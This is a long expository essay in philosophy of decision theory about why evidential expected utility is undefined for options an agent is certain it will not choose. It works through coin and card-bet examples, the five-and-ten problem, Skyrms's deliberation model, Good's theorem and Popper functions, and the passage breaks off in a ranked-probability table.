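# Evidential expected utility of options an agent is certain it will not choose

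## How evidential expected utility becomes undefined

Evidential decision theory is the view that a rational agent should take the option it would be happiest to learn it will take. Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, puts the rule as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Its main rival, causal decision theory, ranks options by what they would cause rather than by what they merely indicate. Philosophers have argued for over fifty years about which theory is right, mostly over cases where an act is a sign of something good but doesn't cause it.

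The evidential theory also has a more basic difficulty, which arises even in cases where everybody agrees about what to do. An agent often knows what it is going to do, and so gives its other options probability zero. The expected utility of those options is then undefined in the usual mathematics, so the theory can fail to compare them with the option the agent will take.

### Credence, utility and options

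An agent's credence in a proposition is its degree of belief that the proposition is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and is as subjective as credence. Diamonds cost more than water, as Ahmed remarks, but the difference in price doesn't matter to a thirsty person.

A proposition here is a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things might be. "It rains in Tokyo on New Year's Day 2020" is the set of all worlds in which it does. Jeffrey treated options as propositions too, so an agent can have a credence in "The agent bets on the horse" just as it can in the proposition about rain. In Leonard Savage's older theory, an act is a function from states of the world to consequences, and the agent has no credences about its own acts. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay comparing the two frameworks, prefers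 Jeffrey's for an agent that regards itself as part of the world it is thinking about. That seems fair, but Jeffrey's framework has a problem because an agent that can have a credence about its own act can have credence zero in it.

The value of an option A in Jeffrey's theory is its evidential expected utility, which Jeffrey called its desirability:

V(A) = the sum, over the possible outcomes O, of P(O|A) × U(O)

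Here U(O) is the utility of the outcome and P(O|A) is the agent's credence in it conditional on A. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies the formula to a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she gives herself a 0.9 chance of a joyless pass (utility 1) and a 0.1 chance of a joyless fail (utility −8), for a total of 0.1. If she doesn't, she gives herself a 0.2 chance of passing and having fun (utility 5) and a 0.8 chance of failing and having fun (utility −2), for a total of −0.6, so she should study.

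The conditional credences carry that whole comparison, and their usual definition is the ratio formula:

P(X|A) = P(X and A) / P(A)

The ratio analysis defines the probability of X given A as the share of the credence on A that also lies on X. When P(A) = 0, there is no credence on A to take a share of. The numerator, P(X and A), is also zero, since "X and A" can't be more probable than A, and 0/0 is not a number. The textbook therefore states Jeffrey's formula only for propositions with credence above zero. The philosopher Hájek describes the ratio analysis as "mute" in such cases and adds that the conditional probability may still be well defined. If he is right, the definition is at fault, and there is a conditional probability for a better definition to capture.

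### The coin that a rational agent will not load

Pruss (2026) gives an ordinary example in *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory*. Someone is about to toss a coin, and the agent will get $5 on heads and $1 on tails. The agent can leave the coin fair or load it so that tails has probability 3/4. Leaving it fair is worth 1/2 × $5 + 1/2 × $1 = $3, and loading it is worth 1/4 × $5 + 3/4 × $1 = $2, so the agent will obviously leave it fair.

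But suppose that the agent is perfectly rational and knows it. From the calculation above, it can conclude that it will leave the coin fair, so its credence that it loads the coin is zero. P(heads|load) and P(tails|load) are then undefined, and so is the $2 expected utility of loading. The agent no longer has anything to compare with the $3 it expects from leaving the coin fair. Pruss adds that if the agent can no longer decide, nothing guarantees how it will act, so its credence in loading the coin should rise above zero. The conditional credences are then defined again, and the reasoning restarts.

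The problem doesn't depend much on the payoffs. In a follow-up a few days later, *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, Pruss (2026) states the general form. Whenever the expected utility of A exceeds that of B, the perfectly rational agent has no chance of doing B, so the expected utility of B is undefined. The only exception is a tie, because a rational agent might then choose either option.

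One reader objected under the original post that P(heads|load) is plainly 1/4, because the description of the case fixes it. This is hard to dispute as a claim about the coin, but it leaves the expected utility undefined in Jeffrey's theory, which has to derive the 1/4 from the agent's unconditional credences. By the ratio formula, those credences yield 0/0. Stipulating the 1/4 changes the theory, because it treats conditional credence as basic rather than derived from unconditional credence (mathematicians call the resulting two-place functions Popper functions). The same reader suggested keeping the answer "P(load) = 0" out of the equations that produce it. That amounts to denying that an agent has such a credence while it is still deliberating, which is a substantive claim about agents.

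### Why Jeffrey's theory has no number to offer

One might hope that the rest of the theory pins down the missing value indirectly. Jeffrey's values hang together by a rule about disjunctions, and sometimes such a rule lets one solve for an unknown. For any two propositions A and B that can't both be true, the rule is

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

So the value of "A or B" is the average of the two values, weighted by credence. If P(B) = 0 and P(A) > 0, the second term vanishes and V(A or B) = V(A), whatever V(B) is. In the coin example, "the coin is left fair or loaded" is worth $3 whether loading is worth $2 or $1 million, so the value of loading can't be worked out from the value of the disjunction. Splitting "load" into "load and heads" and "load and tails" doesn't help either, because both parts have credence zero and the weights are again 0/0.

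Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, gave Jeffrey's theory its axioms and a theorem that recovers numerical credences and utilities from an agent's preferences. His later paper *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* writes the desirability of A as value(A)/prob(A), where value(A) is the sum of the utilities of the worlds in A, each weighted by its probability. If A has probability zero, both value(A) and prob(A) are zero, so the quotient is undefined.

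The axioms of Bolker's theorem exclude options with probability zero. The averaging axiom requires that if an agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that a B with probability zero would violate this axiom, because the agent would then be indifferent between "A or B" and A. In Bolker's theorem, every proposition therefore has positive probability except the impossible one, which has probability zero and is left out of the preference ordering.

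According to Broome, Bolker defends this by saying that one can leave out any proposition to which a person gives probability zero. Broome allows that this may be all right for a single person; his own worry concerns several people who have to share one set of propositions. Leaving the proposition out is probably all right in a theory of what someone prefers among live possibilities, but it looks much worse in a theory of choice, because the agent was supposed to compare that proposition with another.

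*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends the omission as a virtue it calls austerity, meaning that a model of an agent should contain only events the agent thinks possible. A reply in the discussion below the essay accepts that a strong version of austerity rules out counterfactuals about acts the agent is sure it won't perform, and tries to recover what was useful in them. For example, an agent might face a series of choices between two rooms, one holding $100 and the other nothing. After picking the empty room, the agent thinks "I should have gone into the other one". On this account, the useful part of the thought is a lesson about the next pair of rooms. This is plausible for a series, but it gives no value to an option in a choice that comes up only once, or to an option the agent never takes and so has no results to learn from.

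Another oddity arises when the agent is certain it will choose A. If P(A) = 1, then P(O|A) = P(O) for every outcome O, so V(A) equals the value the agent already expects. Leaving the coin fair is worth $3 because the agent already expects $3. Broome sets the scale so that the necessarily true proposition has value zero, and on that scale any option the agent is certain to choose also has value zero, however good or bad it is. That value is correct, but the agent can't use it alone to judge how the option compares with the alternatives.

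### Where the zero comes from

An agent can arrive at credence zero in an option by quite different routes, and it matters which one it took.

The most common reason for an agent to be certain that it won't choose an option is that it has already decided against it. The agent compared the options while both were open, chose one, and trusts itself to carry out that choice. The rejected option gets probability zero only after the comparison, which does little harm because the agent can remember that loading the coin was worth $2. But the agent may need to reconsider. Suppose that after the decision the prize for tails goes up from $1 to $20. The fair coin is now worth $12.50 and the loaded coin would be worth $16.25, so the agent should switch. If it is still certain that it will leave the coin fair, however, the ratio formula leaves the expected utility of loading it undefined, and the remembered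 $2 is out of date.

Knowledge of one's own rationality differs in that the comparison itself produces the zero probability. In Pruss's example, the agent needs the $2 value to work out what a rational agent would do, but working that out makes the value undefined. If the agent was certain of its own rationality from the start and saw the consequences at once, there was no earlier time when it could have compared the options.

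An agent might also deduce its act from its own program, without assuming that it is rational. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. A sufficiently accurate description of that environment gives probability zero to every action the agent will not in fact take, so evidential reasoning can't evaluate any of them. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, tie the problem to the standard idealisation that a Bayesian reasoner gives probability 1 to every logical truth. A program's output on a given input is a logical truth, so an ideal reasoner that knows its own source code should know its own action. They add that realistic agents, who don't see every logical consequence of what they know, may run into the same problem.

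Deduction is the most worrying of these routes because an agent that deduces its choice from its own program may become certain that it will take the worse option. An agent that reasons from its own rationality will at least expect to take the better one.

A learned self-model can serve the same role as the source code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that use one probabilistic model to predict both their observations and their own actions, and that plan by conditioning on an action. If the model gives an action probability zero, its prediction of what follows that action is undefined. To avoid this, the paper assumes a "grain of uncertainty", which means that every finite history has positive probability under the model. This assumption keeps the values defined, but under suitable conditions the self-model converges to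 the agent's actual policy, so its credence in an action that the policy never takes approaches zero without reaching it.

The discussion so far concerns propositions that could have been true. "The agent loads the coin" is true in many possible worlds, but the agent gives those worlds no credence. One can still ask how the coin would be likely to land in them, and 1/4 for heads is a sensible answer. A logically impossible proposition, such as "the agent both loads the coin and doesn't", also has credence zero, but it is true in no possible world, so there are no worlds about which to ask this question.

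A zero-credence option is something the agent is able to do but is certain it won't do. Whether the agent does it is therefore contingent, and it is easy to confuse such an option with an impossible one. A comment under Pruss's first post supposes that the agent is essentially rational, meaning that it could not have acted irrationally, and adds a one-cent bonus for being essentially perfectly rational. The agent is sure of the bonus by its nature, so loading the coin should be worth $2.01. But an agent that loaded the coin would not be perfectly rational and would forfeit the cent, so loading should be worth $2.00. Both answers follow because the supposition that this agent loads the coin is contradictory. A similar confusion can arise with programs. "This agent takes the other option" may be contingent, since the agent might have been running different code, but "This very program, on this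 input, returns the other option" is a logical falsehood if the program doesn't return it. Demski and Garrabrant call conditionals that start from such falsehoods counterlogicals.

### The five-and-ten problem

The agent in Pruss's example is certain it will choose the right act and loses its reason to choose it, while the agent in the five-and-ten problem is certain it will choose the wrong act. This agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money, so it should take the $10.

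The post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes the evidential version of the problem, in which an agent lives in a deterministic universe, knows its own source code, and has a model of the world in which it takes the $5 with probability 1. The value of taking the $5 is $5. To calculate the value of taking the $10, the agent has to condition on an event of probability zero, and the post calls the result "garbage". The agent's choice then depends on details of its decision procedure that the theory leaves open. If the procedure assigns the $10 option a low value, or skips options whose value is undefined, the agent takes the $5. This matches its model of the world, so nothing it observes will lead it to revise the model.

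Certainty of this kind is self-confirming: the agent's certainty that it will choose an option removes or distorts the comparison that could have told against that option. The post makes the arbitrariness vivid with a device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. If the oracle may return anything when asked to condition on an event of probability zero, then there is a consistent arrangement in which the agent always takes the $10 and expects bad things from the $5. There is another, just as consistent, in which it always takes the $5 and expects bad things from the $10. The post also notes that the bad arrangement is extremely unstable. As soon as the agent gives the $10 any positive probability, however small, its estimate of the $10 becomes exactly right. (That depends on the problem being so simple. Nothing about the bill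 varies with how the agent came to take it.)

Demski and Garrabrant present a version for an agent that reasons by proof, in which the agent doesn't need to start out certain of its choice. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If this sentence were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in ordinary logic an "if" sentence with a false first part counts as true. So if the sentence is provable, it is true, and the agent's own logic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P.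 The sentence is therefore provable, and given enough time to search, the agent takes the $5. In the credence version, the $10 option had no defined value, whereas here the agent values it at $0 instead of $10, and further thought doesn't correct the error.

The LessWrong wiki's entry *5-and-10* gives a third form of the argument, in which the agent reasons that it is a money-optimizer, so if it chooses the $5, the $5 must be more money than the $10, and it should therefore choose the $5. This agent still assigns a value to the $5, but does so by changing its beliefs about the bills to fit its belief about itself. Certainty therefore distorts the comparison between the options, rather than eliminating it as in the first version.

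Demski and Garrabrant are interested in this problem because the step from "what I will do" to "what would happen if I did otherwise" remains partly unexplained, even when the agent only has to pick the larger sum. They say they are not worried that intelligent machines will leave $10 bills on tables.

### The card bet

The example of the bills shows the failure clearly but is too simple to distinguish between repairs, since almost any repair that gives the $10 bill a defined value would give it the right one. A bet distinguishes them better. Suppose a sealed card lies in front of the agent, who has credence 1/2 that it is red and 1/2 that it is black. Option A pays 2 for certain. Option B pays 10 if the card is red and loses 10 if it is black. The agent is certain that it will choose A, so P(A) = 1 and P(B) = 0.

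Write x for P(red|B), the agent's credence that the card is red conditional on its choosing B. Then

V(B) = 10x − 10(1 − x) = 20x − 10

A is worth 2, so B is better exactly when x is greater than 0.6. If the choice gives no evidence about the card, x should be 1/2, so V(B) = 0 and the agent is right to choose A. If choosing B would be strong evidence of a red card, with x = 0.9 for example, then V(B) = 8 and the agent would be making a mistake by choosing A.

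The agent's unconditional credences don't determine x. The ratio formula gives 0/0, and the credence of 1/2 in red doesn't constrain x either, since all of that credence is in worlds where the agent chooses A. Requiring the card to be independent of the choice doesn't make x equal 1/2, because the usual test for independence, P(red and B) = P(red) × P(B), becomes 0 = 1/2 × 0, which is true whatever x is. Two agents can therefore have exactly the same unconditional credences about the card and the choice, even if B would be overwhelming evidence of a red card for one and no evidence at all for the other.

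Before the two agents became certain, their credences would have differed. Suppose that each gives B a credence of 0.001. One splits it evenly between "B and red" and "B and black", so its x is 1/2. The other puts 0.0009 on "B and red" and 0.0001 on "B and black", so its x is 0.9. Once both agents give B a credence of zero, their credences no longer differ, though the first should choose A and the second should choose B. To cover options of credence zero, evidential decision theory needs a source for x other than these credences, and the value of B ranges from −10 to 10 as x goes from 0 to 1.

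## The view that no real option has credence zero

The simplest answer is that evidential decision theory doesn't need another source for x, because a rational agent never gives credence zero to anything it could really choose. Some philosophers think a reasonable agent is always unsure enough about itself to give every option a credence above zero. Others accept that an agent can be certain it won't do something, but hold that the act is then no longer an option, so it doesn't matter that its expected utility is undefined.

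### Doubt about one's own choices

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives several reasons why a rational agent needn't be certain what it will do. He is answering Isaac Levi, who argued that a rational agent with credences about its options must be certain that it will choose rationally. Hájek replies that whether someone is rational is a contingent matter, and the evidence about it is usually inconclusive and can be misleading. An agent that is rational now may not stay rational until it chooses, and it may not choose at all. Neth similarly argues, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, that nobody should be certain of responding correctly to new evidence, since a stroke could prevent it.

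Hájek's other reply is that finding the best option takes time. An agent can be certain that it will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational, and until it works that out, it might, for all it knows, choose one of the worse options. He imagines someone weighing many factors in a choice between jobs at two universities when one of the deans adds $10,000 to the salary. The candidate's credence in taking that job would naturally go up, even though the decision is still some way off. In a case like this, the candidate compares the options while both have positive credence, so the ratio formula works.

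This describes most human decisions well, but the view needs the agent to be uncertain about every one of its options. Hájek argues only that a rational agent may be uncertain what it will do, and he rejects regularity, the requirement that every proposition an agent regards as possible should get positive credence. General doubt about one's rationality doesn't guarantee uncertainty about every option. In one of Hájek's examples, a restaurant serves shots of petrol as well as wine, and a diner can suspect that they will order the wrong wine while being certain that they won't order the petrol.

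### The card bet in Skyrms's model of deliberation

Brian Skyrms built a mathematical model of how an agent gets from indecision to near-certainty, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). The agent starts with some credence in each option. It calculates the value of each option, and also the value of its present state of indecision, which is the average of those values weighted by its credences in the options. It then moves some credence towards the options that beat the average, and repeats the calculation. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, gives one of Skyrms's rules for doing this:

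new P(A) = [k × P(A) + C(A)] / [k + the sum of C over all the options]

Here C(A) is the amount by which the value of A exceeds the average, or zero if it doesn't. The number k measures the agent's caution, and a larger k means smaller steps.

In the card bet, A is worth 2 and B is worth 20x − 10, where x is P(red|B). With k = 1, suppose an agent starts with credence 1/2 in each option. If x = 1/2, B is worth 0 and the average is 1. A exceeds the average by 1, so the credence in A rises to (1/2 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 3/4, and the credence in B falls to 1/4. The average is now 1.5, A exceeds it by 0.5, and the credence in B falls to 0.25/1.5 = 1/6. If x = 0.9, B is worth 8, and the same rule raises the agent's credence in B.

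| Step | Credence in B if x = 1/2 | Credence in B if x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 7/8 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 13/14 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 19/20 |

So the two agents end up making different choices, as they should. Neither has trouble valuing B, because B has positive credence at every step. In the x = 1/2 column the credence in B after n steps is 1/(2n + 2), which is one in a thousand after 499 steps and never zero. (The calculation holds x fixed throughout. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that this is an assumption, since an agent may learn things about itself by deliberating that change its conditional credences.)

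Some models of deliberation do end with credence 1 in the chosen option. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1990) observes that the rejected options then have undefined evidential expected utilities at the moment of choice. As the next best thing, he takes the limit of their values as the agent approaches that moment. B is worth 0 at every step in the x = 1/2 column, so its limiting value is also 0, which is correct.

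The model's weak point is its starting credences. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the principle that an agent's present credence should equal its expectation of its later credence: "If you know where you're going, you're already there." An agent that could foresee the x = 1/2 column would know that its credence in B would approach zero, so by this principle it should not have started at 1/2. The calculation therefore suits an agent that hasn't yet worked out that 2 is more than 0, but not Pruss's perfectly rational agent, which sees the consequences of its own rationality immediately.

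Skyrms makes this more precise using the idea of a ratifiable option, which is one that would still have the highest expected utility (calculated in Savage's way, from credences about the states of the world) once the agent supposed that it was going to choose that option. An agent may know that it will take in whatever information arrives and then maximise expected utility, and also know what it would choose after each possible piece of information. Skyrms proves that such an agent gives credence zero to every unratifiable option from the outset. When x = 1/2, B is unratifiable, because an agent about to choose B would still value B at 0 and A at 2. An agent with this much self-knowledge therefore does not start with an intermediate credence in B.

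Hájek responds that an agent that sees the best option at once doesn't deliberate. Even if that is right, the agent still acts, and a theory of rational choice should be able to explain why its act is better than the alternative.

An agent also cannot regain intermediate credences once it has lost them. Conditioning on new information never raises a credence of zero, and Skyrms argues that raising it in any other way exposes the agent to a sure loss. If the agent gives B credence zero, it will give away a bet that pays $1 if it chooses B. If its credence in B later rises to 1/10, it will pay 10 cents to buy the bet back, leaving it 10 cents poorer whatever it chooses. This argument counts against Pruss's suggestion that a perfectly rational agent's credence in loading the coin should rise above zero again when its reasoning breaks down.

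### A donut or a year of torture

Pruss considered the reply that real people are imperfect and so always have some chance of choosing badly, but he was not entirely satisfied with it. One of his reasons involves a choice between a donut and a year of torture. He suggests that anyone, however imperfect, has zero chance of choosing the torture. The expected utility of choosing torture is then undefined, which makes it hard to say why choosing the donut is rational.

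Pruss isn't sure how good this objection is. A defender can reply that the chance is minuscule, not zero, because the person might mishear the question or have a sudden seizure. (Some philosophers would make the credence infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than every positive real number.) This reply is hard to refute by introspection, since nobody can feel the difference between a credence of zero and one of a trillionth. But it makes the case against torture depend on something irrelevant. Even if a doctor ruled out a seizure and a written question ruled out mishearing, the torture would be just as bad and the donut just as clearly the better choice. A tiny positive credence also needn't give the torture the right expected utility, because choosing it would be evidence that something had gone badly wrong with the chooser.

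### Good's theorem

Pruss's other reason for dissatisfaction comes from a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility can expect to do at least as well by looking at free information before choosing as by choosing straight away. In *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, Pruss (2026) gives the example of someone about to bet on a coin that may be fair or double-headed. If a bystander is going to announce how the previous toss landed, the bettor has no reason to avoid hearing it.

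The theorem is easy to see in the card bet, when the choice is no evidence about the card. An agent that has to choose without looking takes A and gets 2. If it can look first, it takes B when the card is red and gets 10, and takes A when the card is black and gets 2. Looking first is therefore worth 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 2 = 6. The general proof compares two quantities:

value of looking first = the sum, over the possible findings E, of P(E) × (the value of the best option given E)

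value of choosing now = the highest value that any single option has when averaged over the same findings

Picking the best option for each finding does at least as well on average as picking one option for all of them, so looking first is worth at least as much as choosing without looking.

This proof assumes that the agent will pick the best option after looking. Skyrms explicitly requires the agent to be certain that it will condition on what it learns and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. He contrasts such an agent with a compulsive loser, who learns correctly and then picks the worst act. In the card bet, a compulsive loser who hasn't looked takes B, which is worth 0. One who has looked takes A when the card is red and B when it is black, for an average of 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (−10) = −4, so free information is harmful for this agent. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*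 accordingly restricts the principle to agents that are certain they will respond rationally.

According to Pruss, philosophers usually read Good's theorem as a claim about what a perfectly rational agent would choose with more information and with less. Anyone who avoids undefined values by insisting that all agents are imperfect cannot read the theorem this way. The agent's certainty that it will choose well causes no problem in Savage's theory, which has no credences about acts. But in Jeffrey's theory, once the agent has seen a red card, it is certain that it will take B, so the value of A is undefined.

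Pruss suggests that the theorem could instead describe the limit as imperfect agents approach perfection. Suppose an agent picks the worse option with probability e, whether or not it has looked at the card. Choosing without looking is then worth 2 − 2e, and looking first is worth 6 − 10e. As e approaches zero, these values approach 2 and 6, and every agent with e above zero gives both options positive credence. Game theorists call such small errors trembles and use them in much the same way.

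Pruss adds that it would be nice not to need the limit. Using the limit preserves the theorem as a claim about what happens as agents make fewer and fewer mistakes. But the perfectly rational agent still has no value for the option it rejects, and on this approach its choice is correct because of how less rational agents behave.

### Saying that it was never an option

The alternative is to accept the certainty and remove the option from the list, as Skyrms recommends for his own model. Pacuit notes that the rule that produced the table can raise an option's credence from zero if someone supplies a value for the option, which conditioning can't do. But Skyrms says that if an agent is absolutely sure it won't do an act, "his deliberation should ignore that act."

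In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz defines the weak thesis as the claim that an agent facing a choice doesn't give credence 0 or 1 to any of the options it is choosing among. The separate strong thesis is that the agent gives them no credences at all. He counts Jeffrey among the supporters of the weak thesis, which may explain why Jeffrey's theory doesn't provide for zero-credence options. In Levi's version, an act that the agent is certain it won't perform is not feasible, even if the agent has the power to do it and would prefer to. Rabinowicz grants this for the sake of argument but calls it controversial.

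Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that Rabinowicz's formulation is too strong, because credence zero isn't always the same as certainty that something won't happen. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but a sequence in which it doesn't is still possible. Levi therefore requires only that every option be a serious possibility, meaning that it is compatible with what the agent fully believes, and an option with credence zero can meet that requirement.

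The difference matters when there are very many options. Levi mentions an agent that can accept a bet at any price between 0 and 1, and so has a continuum of options. At most ten mutually exclusive options can each have a credence above 1/10, at most a hundred can each have one above 1/100, and so on, so if credences are ordinary real numbers, nearly all of the prices must get credence zero. On Rabinowicz's formulation, the agent can't be choosing among all those prices. Levi's formulation allows it to, but the ratio formula still fails for the options with credence zero, even if they are seriously possible.

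A reader's comment under *More on wagers for the perfectly rational* (Pruss 2026) describes a simpler problem case with only two options. Someone must choose between a guaranteed $2 and a guaranteed $1, but knows infallibly, perhaps because God has told them, that they won't pick the $2. The reader argues that the $2 guarantee has no calculable value and so can't be compared with the $1. The result is worse if being certain not to choose an option removes it from the choice, because the $1 is then the only option and therefore the best one, and the person is perfectly rational to take it. On that view, the agent in the five-and-ten problem can't be criticized either, because its certainty that it will take the $5 removes the $10.

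Hájek replies convincingly that being certain you won't do something doesn't make you unable to do it. A diner who is certain to choose the red wine is still able to choose the white. Levi could say that by "available" he means only compatible with the agent's beliefs. In that case, Hájek replies, the principles of rational choice still apply to the unavailable options, since the diner can use them to confirm that the red is better than the white. By the same reasoning, the principles should rank the $2 above the $1 for the person taking the $1.

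Levi recognises a related problem. If an agent is certain it will choose rationally, and the options it is certain it will reject don't count as options, then only rational choices are left and the principles of rational choice rule nothing out. He calls this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", and avoids it by rejecting the credences that lead to it.

The weak thesis also has difficulty with choices an agent foresees. Someone can be certain on Monday that they will turn down a bad offer on Friday. For Friday's choice to be real, that certainty has to disappear when they start to deliberate, even though they have learned nothing that casts doubt on it. Rabinowicz raises this problem for the strong thesis, and it applies equally to the weak one. He suggests that the part of the mind that forms beliefs might keep the prediction while the part that makes choices has no access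 to it. This is probably the most plausible version of the view, but it gives the choosing part credences that differ from the agent's own, and something has to determine those credences, including the value of x in the card bet.

Pruss replies to the reader that if nothing determines the choice in advance, he thinks the story of the $2 and the $1 is impossible. The information that the person won't take the $2 depends on their choice, so they can't also use it in making that choice. God could reveal it only if the revelation made no difference to what they did, for example because they forgot it. For deterministic choices, however, Pruss calls the problem "real and serious", and he notes that a perfectly rational agent is basically deterministic except when its options are tied. A program that can deduce its own output is also deterministic, and it can be certain of its choice without having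 forgotten or misunderstood anything.

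## Popper functions: conditional credence taken as basic

If an agent can be certain what it will do and still have a choice, evidential decision theory needs conditional credences that are defined even when the condition has credence zero. The most direct way to get them is to take conditional credences as basic instead of defining them by the ratio formula. An agent's unconditional credence in X is then its credence in X conditional on something trivially true. Karl Popper, after whom Popper functions are named, and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi developed systems of this kind in the 1950s.

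### Why reverse the order of definition

Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, imagines someone throwing an infinitely fine dart at the line from 0 to 1. If the throw favours no part of the line, the dart has probability zero of landing on any given point, such as 1/4. But the probability that it lands on 1/4, given that it lands on 1/4, is plainly 1, and given that it lands on either 1/4 or 3/4, the probability is plainly 1/2. The ratio formula leaves both probabilities undefined, because it gives 0/0 in each case.

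Hájek also has a finite example, so the problem is not limited to infinite cases. Someone rolls a die, learns that it landed odd, and conditions on that, so "the die landed even" now has credence zero. The probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, is still 1. An agent that has made up its mind is in a similar position. The example is also a problem for the approach of approximating a zero-probability condition by conditions with positive probability and taking the limit, because the die has no sequence of conditions like the smaller and smaller intervals around a point on a line.

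In other examples, the condition may have no probability at all. Quantum mechanics gives the probability that a particle turns out spin-up given that a physicist measures its spin in a certain direction, and laboratory statistics bear the number out. It gives no probability that the physicist will decide to make the measurement. Hájek makes the same point about Jeffrey's formula, which needs the probabilities of outcomes given acts, although evidential decision theory doesn't require the agent to have credences in the acts themselves. (He later argued that agents may well have such credences, but this point about the formula doesn't depend on that.)

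People sometimes defend taking conditional probability as basic by arguing that all probability is really conditional, since any judgement of probability relies on background information. Makinson (2011), in *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, is unconvinced, because a two-place function still depends on the choice of a set of possibilities, and adding a third place to record that choice would only start a regress. He thinks a better reason is that we sometimes want to condition on a proposition of probability zero, which the ratio formula doesn't allow. This narrower reason is enough for decision theory, because options an agent is certain not to choose are propositions of this kind.

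### The axioms

Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, give a compact set of axioms. For any propositions A, B, X and Y:

1. P(A|A) = 1, so every proposition is certain given itself.
2. Unless P(not-A|A) = 1, the credences conditional on A obey the ordinary laws of probability. In particular, the credences in two incompatible propositions add up.
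3. P(X and Y|A) = P(X|A) × P(Y|X and A). This is the multiplication rule.
4. If P(A|B) = 1 and P(B|A) = 1, then P(X|A) = P(X|B) for every X. Two conditions that guarantee each other are interchangeable.

The multiplication rule replaces the ratio formula. If A is trivially true, the rule becomes P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X). When P(X) is positive, dividing by it gives the ratio formula. When P(X) is zero, the rule becomes 0 = 0 × P(Y|X), which holds for any value of P(Y|X). Easwaran (2014) points out in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* that the product form can therefore hold where the ratio is undefined.

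The rule still constrains the credences that have zero-probability conditions. Suppose the dart lands on 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the three points are equally likely given that it does. Then

P(1/4 | one of the three) = P(1/4 or 3/4 | one of the three) × P(1/4 | 1/4 or 3/4)

The left side is 1/3 and the first factor on the right is 2/3, so the last factor has to be 1/2. Anyone who accepts the first two values has to accept the third, even though all of these conditions have probability zero.

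Rényi's axioms are much the same, except that his function comes with a list of permitted conditions. Halpern, in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, presents them this way and leaves the empty set off the list. Popper's function takes every proposition as a condition, even a contradiction, so it needs a convention for conditions such as contradictions, which the exception in axiom 2 provides. A condition A is abnormal if P(not-A|A) = 1, and the axioms then imply that P(X|A) = 1 for every proposition X. All other conditions are normal. This resembles how everything follows from a contradiction in logic, since A and its negation both have probability 1 given A. These four axioms allow every condition to be abnormal. Koons (2025), in *Popper Functions*, lists a different set of six, the first of which excludes this by requiring at least one conditional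 probability to differ from 1.

An agent would badly misvalue an abnormal option. If loading the coin were abnormal in Pruss's example, heads and tails would both have probability 1 given that the agent loads it. Jeffrey's formula would then value loading at 1 × $5 + 1 × $1 = $6, which is more than the $3 for leaving the coin fair. The $6 is not an average of the payoffs, because the weights add up to 2. If the agent also listed an outcome in which the coin lands on its edge and pays $100, loading would be valued at $106.

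Contradictions are always abnormal, and in Popper's system propositions with positive probability never are. Popper's axioms leave open the status of consistent propositions with probability zero, which Makinson calls the critical zone. Makinson quotes Hugues Leblanc's reason for wanting this freedom, which is that some statement might be so unbelievable that anyone who believed it would believe anything, even though it isn't a contradiction. In Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's 1940 system, every consistent proposition is a normal condition. An evidential decision theorist should agree with her at least about options, since an abnormal option has no sensible value.

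### The coin example as a ranked list

A Popper function assigns a value to every pair of propositions. When there are only finitely many possible worlds, it reduces to a short list of ordinary probability distributions. Halpern proves that each such function corresponds to exactly one ranked list in which no two distributions give positive probability to the same world.

Rank 1 of the list contains the agent's credences in the worlds that have positive credence. Rank 2 contains the probabilities that result from setting those worlds aside and supposing that the truth lies among the others. Each later rank repeats this step with the worlds still left, until there are none or the remaining ones form an abnormal condition. P(X|A) is the result of applying the ratio formula to the first distribution in the list that gives A a positive probability. Halpern compares this to an agent with a series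 of hypotheses about how the world works. If the agent observes something that its main hypothesis gave probability zero, it discards that hypothesis and uses the next one.

Here is a list for the agent that is certain it will leave the coin fair:

| | Fair, heads | Fair, tails | Loaded, heads | Loaded, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

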